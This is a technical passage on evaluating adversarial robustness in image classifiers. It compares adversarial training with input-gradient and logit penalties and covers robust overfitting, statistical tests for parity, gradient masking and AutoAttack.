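(1/α) · log(1 + exp(αx))

Its second derivative peaks at α/4, and as α grows the function approaches ReLU. They tested three such families with α from 1 to 50 and found the best robust accuracy when the peak was between 4 and 10. The range was similar for two architectures, three adversarial training methods and both CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was:

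| Activation | Peak second derivative | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 51.37% |
| GeLU | 0.80 | 51.69% |
| SiLU (also called Swish) | 0.5 | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 43.11% |
| Best tuned activation | 7 | 54.79% |

SiLU is 3.3 points worse than ReLU here, but it was 1.8 points better in the ResNet-50 ablation. The peak also does not explain how the standard functions rank, since ELU has a higher peak than GeLU but does much worse. The tuned activation had an advantage because Yu and colleagues tried many values of α for it, but only one setting for each standard function. They trained each network once, but a 3-point lead is probably too large to be chance alone.

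They did not test a gradient penalty, for which the best range could be different. With the function above, a peak of 7 requires α = 28. The second derivative is then above half its peak only in a band about 0.13 wide, compared with 3.5 at α = 1. Most units would receive inputs outside that band, where the penalty would have almost as little curvature to use as in a ReLU network.

### Training length and robust overfitting

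Adversarial training can make a network less robust if it runs for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet at 4/255, continuing to train a published network reduced its robust test accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%. Accuracy on attacked training images kept improving, so they called the problem robust overfitting.

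The remedy is early stopping, or keeping the checkpoint that does best under attack on held-out images. Rice and colleagues used it with ordinary PGD training and got 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES under the same attack. The TRADES code stopped training one epoch after the learning rate fell. When Rice and colleagues let it run to the end, robust accuracy dropped from 55.9% to 49.4%. TRADES's 9-point lead over the retrained baseline in Zhang and colleagues' table may therefore be largely due to when each run stopped.

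Rice and colleagues chose those checkpoints using the test set, which favours the method slightly. In another experiment they chose the checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images instead, and its robust accuracy was only 0.2 points below that of the best checkpoint on the test set.

Single-step adversarial training can fail more suddenly. On the Swin Transformer, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that it was only 0.8 points behind the gradient penalty under ten-step PGD just before it collapsed at epoch 43, so a comparison at epoch 40 would have shown a near tie. At epoch 57, it still had 52% accuracy under the single-step attack used in training, but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The gradient penalty did not collapse in this way.

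*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) confirms robust overfitting and reports that it is more severe at larger training perturbation budgets and fairly mild at 2/255. A sweep that always uses the last checkpoint will therefore understate the performance of adversarial training most at the strong end of its accuracy–robustness curve.

More training data can remove the problem. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added images generated by a diffusion model to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They kept the amount of training per epoch the same and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

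| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |

With 20 million generated images, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without them, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the robust accuracy of even the best checkpoint, from 54.57% to 53.13%. So the right training length depends on the data, and both methods in a comparison need access to the same images. Wang and colleagues did not test whether generated images help a gradient penalty as much as they help adversarial training.

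Researchers still treat robust overfitting as a problem in 2026. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* describes generated data as arguably the most effective remedy.

### Weight decay and other overlooked settings

Pang and colleagues compared the recipes behind about 20 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and found that they were highly inconsistent. Weight decay, for instance, took three different values. They retrained a WideResNet with two of the common values and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

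| Weight decay | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

TRADES leads by about 2 points in each row. But PGD training with the higher weight decay beats TRADES with the lower one by 1.3 points, so unequal weight decay can reverse the ranking.

Matching on clean accuracy would not reveal the error. In PGD training, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased robust accuracy by 5.8 points, from 46.43% to 52.19%, but changed clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

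Other settings affect clean accuracy more than robustness. While attacked images are generated during training, batch normalisation can use either the current batch's statistics or stored averages. In Pang and colleagues' WideResNet, using the stored averages raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.3 points. A clean-image penalty has no equivalent setting because it generates no attacked images, but a 1.3-point change in adversarial training's clean accuracy would change the penalty weight needed to match the two methods.

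Their recommended recipe is also out of date. They found that a batch size of 128 worked best on CIFAR-10, but Wang and colleagues got their best result at 2,048, the largest size they tried, after adding 5 million generated images.

### Equal recipes, equal trials and equal compute

Using one recipe for both methods makes the comparison easy to interpret, but it favours whichever method the recipe was designed for. The ResNet-50 penalty, for instance, used a recipe that other researchers had developed for adversarial training. If each method has its own recipe, the difference between them also reflects how much effort went into each recipe. Tuning both with the same effort, measured in trials or computation, is fairer.

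With equal trials, each method gets the same number of training runs with different settings, say 20. On the Swin Transformer, 20 adversarial runs would take as much compute as 32 penalty runs. Equal compute is therefore the more suitable comparison for someone with a fixed amount of compute, but equal trials are better for testing whether a network learns something from attacked images that it cannot learn from a penalty.

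Neither rule is enough if one method has more settings to tune. Twenty trials might cover λ well but leave the penalty's learning rate and warm-up almost unexplored. One check is to plot the best validation result so far against the number of trials. If one method's curve is still rising when the trials run out, the comparison understates that method's performance.

Brooks and colleagues' tuning shows that the number of trials and the amount of computation can be very different measures of effort. Their grid for the margin penalty had 36 combinations of learning rate, batch size and λ. DyART took much more computation, so its first grid had 15 combinations, each with 25 epochs of ordinary training and only three of DyART. They then trained the ten best for 200 DyART epochs. The penalty had more full-length trials, but DyART may well have used more computation in total.

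Training runs with equal compute can also differ in model size and amount of data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used scaling laws to choose both. It reports that, with the same training compute, its network of 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about 1 point under AutoAttack.

### Sampling error and paired tests

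A test set is a sample, so measured accuracy varies by chance. For a true accuracy p and n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, this is 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 images and 0.5 on 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, which is roughly 3 points on 1,000 images and 1 point on 10,000.

If two networks each have 50% accuracy on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either accuracy alone, or 2.2 points with 1,000 images each and 0.7 with 10,000. But researchers nearly always attack both networks on the same images, and many of those are easy or hard for both. A paired test, such as McNemar's test, uses only the images on which the networks disagree.

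Suppose networks A and B disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 images, with only A correct on 550 and only B on 450. A leads by 100 images, or 1 point. The standard error of the lead is about √1,000, or 32 images, so the lead is more than three standard errors. If we treated the two results as independent, the standard error would be 71 images, and the same lead could easily be chance.

A paired test needs per-image results, but published tables usually give only totals. Every accuracy in the ResNet-50 ablation is a multiple of 0.02%, which suggests 5,000 test images. If so, the unpaired standard error of the difference between two of its adversarially trained networks is about 0.9 points. Sampling error could therefore explain the 1.0-point gain from GeLU under adversarial training, but not the 23.2-point gain under the penalty.

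### Variation between training runs

A paired test can show that one trained network is better than another, but not that one method is better, because retraining the same network with a different random seed gives a different result. The seed changes the starting weights or the order of the images. Wang and colleagues trained one configuration five times and got a robust accuracy of 63.35% ± 0.12. On ImageNet, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports 49.40% ± 0.44 for one adversarially trained architecture and 51.62% ± 0.02 for another.

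If the standard deviation between runs is 0.44 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.62. Two runs of the same method would differ by more than 1.2 points about one time in twenty. Five runs per method would reduce the standard error of the difference between the two methods' averages to 0.28.

Each method needs its own repeated runs, because a penalty that is sensitive to the learning rate early in training may vary more between seeds than adversarial training does. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report no repeated training runs for their penalty, so its variation between seeds is unknown. With several runs of each method, an experimenter can resample both the runs and the test images many times and recalculate the gap each time. This gives an interval that accounts for variation between training runs and in the sample of test images.

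Trying many settings also inflates the best setting's validation score. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 50%, and their errors on 1,000 validation images are independent. The best of them will look about 3 points better than it is. Testing every setting on the same images reduces this bias but does not remove it.

### Setting a margin for parity

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be large. On 1,000 images, an unpaired gap of 2 points has a 95% interval from about −2.4 to 6.4, so the methods could be equal or one could be 6 points better.

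To claim parity, the experimenter has to decide beforehand how large a gap would be too small to matter, for example 1 point in either direction. An equivalence test then supports parity only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside that margin. The 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. An experimenter who chose the margin after seeing a gap of 2.5 points could set it at 3 points to make the result look like parity.

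If two equally accurate networks disagree on 10% of images, a paired test needs about 8,600 images for an 80% chance of showing that their accuracies are within 1 point of each other. If they disagree on 20%, it needs about 17,000, more than the whole CIFAR-10 test set. These figures apply to two particular networks, and a claim about the methods would also have to allow for variation between training runs.

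Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe the final accuracies of their two GeLU networks as extremely similar. Adversarial training leads by 2.6 points in robust accuracy, with an unpaired 90% interval of about 1.1 to 4.2 points on 5,000 images. The two networks would fail the test for parity with a margin of 1 point and pass with a margin of 5 points, but at 5 points the Swin penalty would also count as equal to adversarial training.

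## How a penalty can hide gradients without adding robustness

A test of whether two networks have equal robust accuracy is valid only if the attack works about equally well on both. A penalty can break this condition by masking gradients, which makes them a poor guide to the nearest error. PGD then misses adversarial examples in the penalised network, so the network looks more robust than it is. Using more test images or more training runs would not reveal the problem.

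### Confident outputs make the gradient vanish

Most attacks try to raise the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss with respect to the input is Jᵀ(p − y), which multiplies the slopes of the class scores, J, by the errors in the predicted probabilities, p − y. When the network is confidently right, p − y is close to zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes even if the slopes are steep.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant can hide gradients without changing any decision. If a two-class network gives the correct class a lead of 2, and that lead can fall by 10 per unit of distance, the nearest error is 0.2 away.

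| Scores multiplied by | Lead | Size of the loss gradient | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.19 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.0000002 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic | 0.2 |

An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it still moves in the right direction in the second row but has no direction to follow in the third.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on another group's CIFAR-10 network. They divided its class scores by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100-step PGD each time. With the original scores, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective, but dividing the scores gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The network's accuracy was 81.30% on clean inputs, 79.67% under an improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy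 loss, and 40.22% under AutoAttack, which also attacks other losses. Dividing the scores takes almost no effort, and if robust accuracy then drops sharply, the original figure was too high.

An input-gradient penalty could encourage this kind of masking. Moving from the first row of the table to the second removes nearly all of the penalty and also lowers the classification loss. For a misclassified image whose correct class trails by 2, however, multiplying the scores by 10 raises the gradient from 8.8 to 100. The risk of masking should therefore be greatest when the penalty is light and the network fits nearly all its training images.

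### A smaller gradient at the same distance from an error

Shrinking the scores can also make a network look more robust than it is. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, estimate the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes the label from y to j as

ε_L = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

Here z_y and z_j are the network's scores for the two classes, so the numerator is the correct class's lead and the denominator is how fast an attack can reduce that lead. Dividing the scores in the example by 20 cuts the lead to 0.1 and its slope to 0.5. The loss gradient falls by 80%, from 1.19 to 0.24, but the nearest error is still 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 away.

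PGD still works here because the gradient points in the same direction as before. But it would be a mistake to treat gradient size as a measure of robustness, or to match two networks on gradient size without checking the lead.

Shafahi and colleagues saw this happen on MNIST with label smoothing, which trains a network towards targets such as 90% for the correct class instead of 100%. Label smoothing shrank the gradients, but it also shrank the leads sharply, and robustness fell slightly. Adversarial training also reduced the leads, but it reduced the gradients far more, so the distance to an error grew.

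Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, forced the scores into a small range by passing them through tanh. The networks were still vulnerable when the values entering tanh were large, so small scores alone did not protect them.

The ratio ε_L is only a first-order estimate. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicted 54.97% robust accuracy at 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues call the approximation fairly accurate because the network's measured accuracy was 55.57% and 56.22% under single-step attacks. Under twenty-step PGD, the same network's accuracy was 45.84%.

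### A small gradient at the image and a large one nearby

The gradient can also be small at the clean image and large a short distance away. Suppose images lie on a line, the clean image is at x = 0, the attack budget is 0.1, and the lead of the correct class is

- 1 + 2x for x up to 0.04
- 1.08 − 27(x − 0.04) for x above 0.04.

The lead reaches zero at x = 0.08, so there is an error within the budget. But the slope at the clean image is only 2, which suggests that the nearest error is 0.5 away, five times the budget. If the lead fell in a straight line to the same error, its slope would be 12.5. A penalty that changed that straight line into the actual curve would reduce the slope at the clean image by 84% without moving the error.

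The slope at the image also points away from the error. A single-step attack moves left, where the lead shrinks slowly, and stops at −0.1 with a lead of 0.8. PGD from the clean image ends at the same place, however many steps it takes. PGD from a random point succeeds only if it starts to the right of 0.04, which happens 30% of the time. Ten random starts would have a 97% chance of finding the error.

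When an image has thousands of pixels, starting points that lead to an error can be much rarer. If only one in 1,000 does, an attack with ten restarts finds an error about 1% of the time, and an attack with 10,000 restarts almost always finds one.

### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced two penalties that seemed to provide robustness without training on attacked images. Clean logit pairing penalises the difference between the class scores, or logits, of two random clean images, which usually belong to different classes. Kannan and colleagues included it as a control for adversarial logit pairing and were surprised that it gave high robustness on MNIST and on SVHN's house numbers. They suspected that it worked by keeping the scores small, so they also tried logit squeezing, which penalises the size of the scores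 directly. They described both as competitive defences that needed much less computation than adversarial training.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) retrained these defences, adding Gaussian noise to the training images as Kannan and colleagues had done. They then searched for better PGD settings than the defaults. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 MNIST test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The default attack takes 40 steps of 0.01, and the stronger attacks take 200 steps of about 0.2.

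| Training | Clean | Default PGD | Stronger PGD, 1 start | Stronger PGD, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The strongest attack lowers accuracy by 7 points for adversarial training and by 66 points for logit squeezing. Plots of the loss around individual images show why restarts matter. The logit penalties produced loss surfaces with many local peaks where PGD can get stuck, and for some images only certain starting points led to an error.

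On CIFAR-10, changing the attack reversed the ranking of logit squeezing and adversarial training. At a budget of 16/255, logit squeezing had 27.0% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 16.0% for adversarial training. With 400 larger steps and 100 restarts, logit squeezing fell to 1.7%, adversarial training to 6.7%, and clean logit pairing to zero.

An attack that doesn't compute gradients does not always expose the problem. Mosbach and colleagues also ran SPSA, which estimates a direction from the network's outputs at nearby points. On MNIST, the network trained with logit squeezing kept 54.1% accuracy under this attack, because the same local peaks can trap an attack that follows an estimated gradient.

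Adversarial logit pairing, which does use attacked images, held up better. On MNIST, training on clean images with this penalty gave 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, about the same as adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues had reported a far larger benefit on ImageNet, from 3.9% to 27.9% robust accuracy under attacks of up to ten steps. But Mosbach and colleagues cite a later test by Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye in which the accuracy of an ImageNet model trained this way fell to 0.6%.

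### Label smoothing as a replacement for adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues argued that much heavier label smoothing or logit squeezing, combined with Gaussian noise, could replace adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their logit-squeezed network had 90.49% clean accuracy and 52.30% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 87.25% and 45.84% for the adversarially trained network. The squeezed network therefore appeared better on both measures.

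Shafahi and colleagues checked for gradient masking in several ways. An attack with an unlimited budget reduced accuracy to zero, as it should. Plots of the loss around eight images, along random directions, looked smooth. Nine restarts lowered robust accuracy only to 49.86%, but an attack with 1,000 steps lowered it to 40.94%. They call this a slight decrease, although it is more than 11 points and puts the network below the adversarially trained one, which it had appeared to beat.

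Changing the loss that the attack maximises could matter just as much. One of their smoothed networks had 53.93% robust accuracy when PGD used the cross-entropy loss and 40.68% when it used the difference between class scores.

Later work tested the penalties without added noise against stronger attacks. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with label smoothing alone. Its robust accuracy was 49.4% under 5-step PGD, 34.4% under 20 steps and 7.2% under 1,000 steps. An adversarially trained network fell only from 45.3% at 20 steps to 45.2% at 1,000. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing gave a robust accuracy of just 0.2% under 20 steps.

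Kanai and colleagues found that networks trained with squeezing or smoothing kept between 20% and 38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. They took this as evidence that these penalties do more than hide gradients. However, a targeted version of PGD, which tries to reach a chosen wrong class, reduced the accuracy of all these networks to 0.0% at the same budget. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, so the lower targeted result overrides the Square Attack result.

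They ran a more specific check on their own defence, a bounded function applied to the class scores. They suspected that its shape might mislead attacks, so they replaced it with the similar tanh function while generating attacked images. On a network trained without attacked images, this did not make the attack more successful at budgets below 10/255, which suggested that the function was not hiding gradients. The targeted attack nevertheless reduced that defence's accuracy to 0.0% at 8/255 too, so the check had ruled out only one source of masking.

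These results do not fully settle what heavy noise adds. Neither Summers and Dinneen nor Kanai and colleagues used it, and Mosbach and colleagues used less noise than Shafahi and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. The 40.94% for the squeezed network may therefore include some real robustness, but it was measured with a single attack method and does not support a claim of parity.

Logit penalties may still help when combined with adversarial training. In Kanai and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-18, squeezing raised robust accuracy under the targeted attack from 46.1% to 47.4%, and smoothing raised it to 47.6%. They trained each setting only once for this test, so gains of this size could be due to chance.

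### Whether input-gradient penalties hide gradients

We can infer little about input-gradient penalties from the failures of logit penalties. A logit penalty limits the scores at the training images without measuring how fast they change when the image changes. An input-gradient penalty does measure this, so it should give some protection against very small perturbations, unless the network lowers the penalty by inflating its scores. Its main weakness is that it checks the slope at only one point, so it can miss a surface that bends nearby, as in the one-dimensional example.

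The apparent robustness from Brooks and colleagues' margin penalty collapsed under AutoAttack, which is the clearest sign that a penalty of this kind can mask gradients. But that penalty rewards a large estimated distance to the decision boundary, much like ε_L, and a network can raise the estimate in ways that would not lower a plain penalty on gradient size. The result therefore shows that gradient masking is a risk, not that such penalties fail in general.

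Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of a network trained with Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty to 0%. The attack succeeded by following the network's gradients, so this result is not evidence that the penalty masked them.

The best evidence against masking comes from the ImageNet experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. Their penalised Swin Transformer stayed robust against AutoAttack, which uses several losses and includes an attack that needs no gradients. A network whose robustness came mostly from inflated scores would probably have done much worse. They also found that the penalised network's input gradients look like the images, as they do in adversarially trained networks. This is weaker evidence because it concerns only the gradient at the clean image.

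Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability rose with gradient size under every attack they tried. This also counts against masking, though they used small perturbation budgets and only attacks that follow gradients. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test two networks trained with a related penalty on curvature, and measured robust accuracies 2.9 and 2.6 points lower than the penalty's inventors had reported. The corresponding drop for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 3.0 points, so the curvature penalty shows no more sign of masking than adversarial training does.

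### Catastrophic overfitting in one-step adversarial training

Adversarial training can also hide gradients if its attack is too weak. In the one-dimensional example, a single-step attack always lands at −0.1, where the network is right. Training on that attacked image would change the network little and would never reach the error at 0.08. A network can therefore reduce its training loss by reshaping the loss surface so that the single step lands where the network is right.

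When this happens suddenly during training, researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. The single-step Swin Transformer that fell to 9.78% under PGD is an example.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) reports a more extreme case on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained with FGSM had 78.4% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under both 50-step PGD and AutoAttack. Li and Yu also tracked how far the loss departed from a straight line around the training images. Robust accuracy collapsed in less than one epoch, and the departure jumped at the same point in training. TRADES, which used ten attack steps, kept the departure close to zero throughout.

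A few more attack steps can change the result. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps, then attacked each one towards every possible wrong class.

| PGD steps in training | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.91% | 46.03% | 46.14% |
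| Clean accuracy | 84.42% | 83.67% | 87.70% | 87.20% | 86.78% |

Comparing a penalty with one- or two-step adversarial training to equalise computation could therefore make the penalty look far better than it would against four-step training. Evaluating with the same weak attack used in training would bias the comparison against the penalty.

### The local linearity penalty

Qin and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the bending itself. They define the local linearity measure as

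γ(ε, x) = maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|

γ is the largest gap within the budget between the true loss and the straight-line prediction from the clean image. In the one-dimensional example, if the loss is minus the lead, it rises by 1.54 between x = 0 and x = 0.1. The slope at the image predicts a fall of 0.2, so γ is 1.74. A gradient penalty would measure only the slope at the image, which has magnitude 2.

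For any perturbation δ within the budget, the change in loss is at most |δ·∇L(x)| + γ. The penalised objective therefore includes both parts:

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ\*·∇L(x)|

where δ\* is the perturbation at which the straight-line prediction is most wrong, and λ and μ are penalty weights.

A steep but perfectly straight loss has γ = 0, so the first penalty alone might seem to permit large gradients. Qin and colleagues show that cross-entropy largely prevents this, because the loss itself curves when an attack changes the scores. If p_y is the predicted probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss, then

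|δ·∇L(x)| ≤ √(2(γ + e)/p_y)

With p_y = 0.9, γ = 0.05 and a negligible e, the slope can add at most 0.33 to the loss. This guarantee depends on how accurate the approximation is, but an experiment supports it. A network trained with μ = 0 and only two PGD steps to find δ\* had 44.50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a network trained with two-step adversarial training had none.

They then compared full versions of the methods, all with a smooth activation, on a slightly narrower WideResNet. The weak attack takes 20 steps, and the strong one targets every wrong class.

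| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% | 7.97 |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% | 2.15 |
| Curvature penalty | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% | 3.13 |
| Local linearity penalty | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% | 3.11 |

Adversarial training leads the linearity penalty by 2.5 points under the weak attack and trails it by 2.3 under the strong one. The weak attack overstates the robustness of the adversarially trained network most, and Qin and colleagues suggest that this network may be masking its gradients to some extent. An independent test supports their result for the linearity penalty. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, and only one, a larger network trained with this penalty, did not fall below its reported robust accuracy. It scored 52.84%, against a reported 52.81%.

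On ImageNet at 4/255, the penalty with two PGD steps had 47.0% robust accuracy after 7 hours of training, compared with 39.7% after 36 hours for 30-step adversarial training. At 16/255, both methods had about 6% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was 51.2% with the penalty and 64.1% with adversarial training.

Li and Yu prevented catastrophic overfitting in single-step adversarial training by adding a similar penalty and changing the attack loss. Their basic version beat seven-step PGD training by 5.7 points under 50-step PGD, but by only 0.9 under AutoAttack. Even without catastrophic overfitting, most of its apparent advantage depended on the attack used for evaluation.

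Training with the local linearity penalty uses perturbed images, because it has to search the whole perturbation budget for the point where the linear approximation of the loss is least accurate. If the penalty outperforms adversarial training, that does not show that a network can become robust from clean images alone. The search can miss the worst point, as PGD can, so a low measured γ does not rule out gradient masking.

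## Testing both methods with AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Both methods can mask gradients, so a fair comparison needs attacks that still work when ordinary PGD fails. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test of this kind. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Because it doesn't have to be tuned for each network, an experimenter is less likely to accidentally attack one method harder than the other.

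### How AutoAttack works

The first two attacks use Auto-PGD. Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, and the best size varies from network to network. Auto-PGD starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows. With 100 iterations and a budget of ε, it works as follows:

1. The first step has size 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. Each later move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move.
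2. The attack checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations.
3. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change then.
4. After halving the step size, it returns to the best point found so far.

At a budget of 8/255, the first 22 steps have size 16/255. If only 16 of them raise the loss, the attack cuts the step size to 8/255 and continues from its best point.

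Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, giving each attack the same number of iterations. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. On most of the other 11, PGD did best with a fixed step of 2ε. Steps that large turn PGD into something like a random search, so Croce and Hein suspect that these networks had masked gradients.

One Auto-PGD attack maximises the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. The other uses the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. For an image with correct class y and class scores z, its basic form is

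DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the correct class's lead, so the loss becomes positive only when the network is wrong. If the scores are 6, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4. The gradient does not change either, so a network cannot hide from this loss by inflating its scores. Attacking the plain difference between scores also avoids most of the problem, but that difference still changes with the scale of the scores. In Croce and Hein's tests, it gave robust accuracies up to 21 points worse (higher) than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better.

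AutoAttack uses a targeted version that pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎))

The new denominator is necessary because the old one would keep the loss at −1 whenever the target was the third-ranked class. The attack tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

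The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current point, then steps towards that boundary while staying close to the original image. FAB uses the gradients of the class scores, so a vanishing cross-entropy gradient does not stop it.

The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it moves the model's scores closer to a misclassification. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 tries per image.

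AutoAttack then combines the results image by image. Suppose one attack fools a network on images 1 to 5 out of ten, and another on images 4 to 8. Each attack alone leaves 50% robust accuracy, but only images 9 and 10 withstand both, so the combined robust accuracy is 20%.

### Which attack works against which kind of masking

Four of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested show why the attacks need to differ. The table gives robust accuracy under each attack at 8/255, except for the second network, which was tested at the nearly identical 0.031.

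| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for the cross-entropy training loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-winners-take-all activation | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Jacobian penalty | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

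The first network looks almost perfectly robust to an attack that uses the cross-entropy loss, but an attack with a different loss breaks it completely. The second uses an activation that makes its output jump abruptly, so gradients are a poor guide to how the output changes nearby, and random search works best. On the third network, FAB is the strongest single attack, but the four attacks together lower robust accuracy by almost 2 points more than FAB alone.

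Each attack also falls behind the best one on at least one network. The network with the Jacobian penalty kept 71.43% accuracy under Square Attack, although almost every image had an adversarial example within the budget. High accuracy under Square Attack is therefore weak evidence that a network isn't masking its gradients. Targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable attack, never more than 12 points behind the best on any network. The other three each fell 59 to 89 points behind on their worst network.

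The best attack also depends on the dataset. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest, or tied for strongest, on all nine networks, including the adversarially trained ones. A comparison of defences on MNIST should therefore include a gradient-free attack, even if neither network shows signs of gradient masking.

### Published defences under the same attacks

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test over 50 networks from 35 papers. Of the 49 deterministic networks, 13 had robust accuracy more than 10 points below the published figure, and eight of those were more than 30 points below it.

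The tests included defences with a Jacobian, curvature or local linearity penalty. The table compares them with two adversarially trained networks, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column, calculated from the results for each attack, gives the drop in accuracy from Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss to the full AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack | Change, in points | Drop from Auto-PGD, in points |
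|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty (Chan and colleagues) | 93.79% | 15.5% | 0.26% | −15.24 | 1.80 |
| Curvature penalty (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues), WideResNet | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% | −2.90 | 3.22 |
| Curvature penalty, ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.3% | 33.70% | −2.60 | 2.95 |
| Local linearity penalty (Qin and colleagues) | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% | +0.03 | 2.86 |
| Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | −3.00 | 0.71 |
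| Adversarial, early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% | −4.58 | 3.58 |

The change from the reported figure depends heavily on how hard the researchers attacked their own network. Qin and colleagues' figure barely moved because they had already used PGD with 180 restarts and 200 iterations. The last column is a better check for masking because every network faced the same attacks. The curvature and local linearity penalties lost about 3 points, which is within the range for the two adversarially trained networks.

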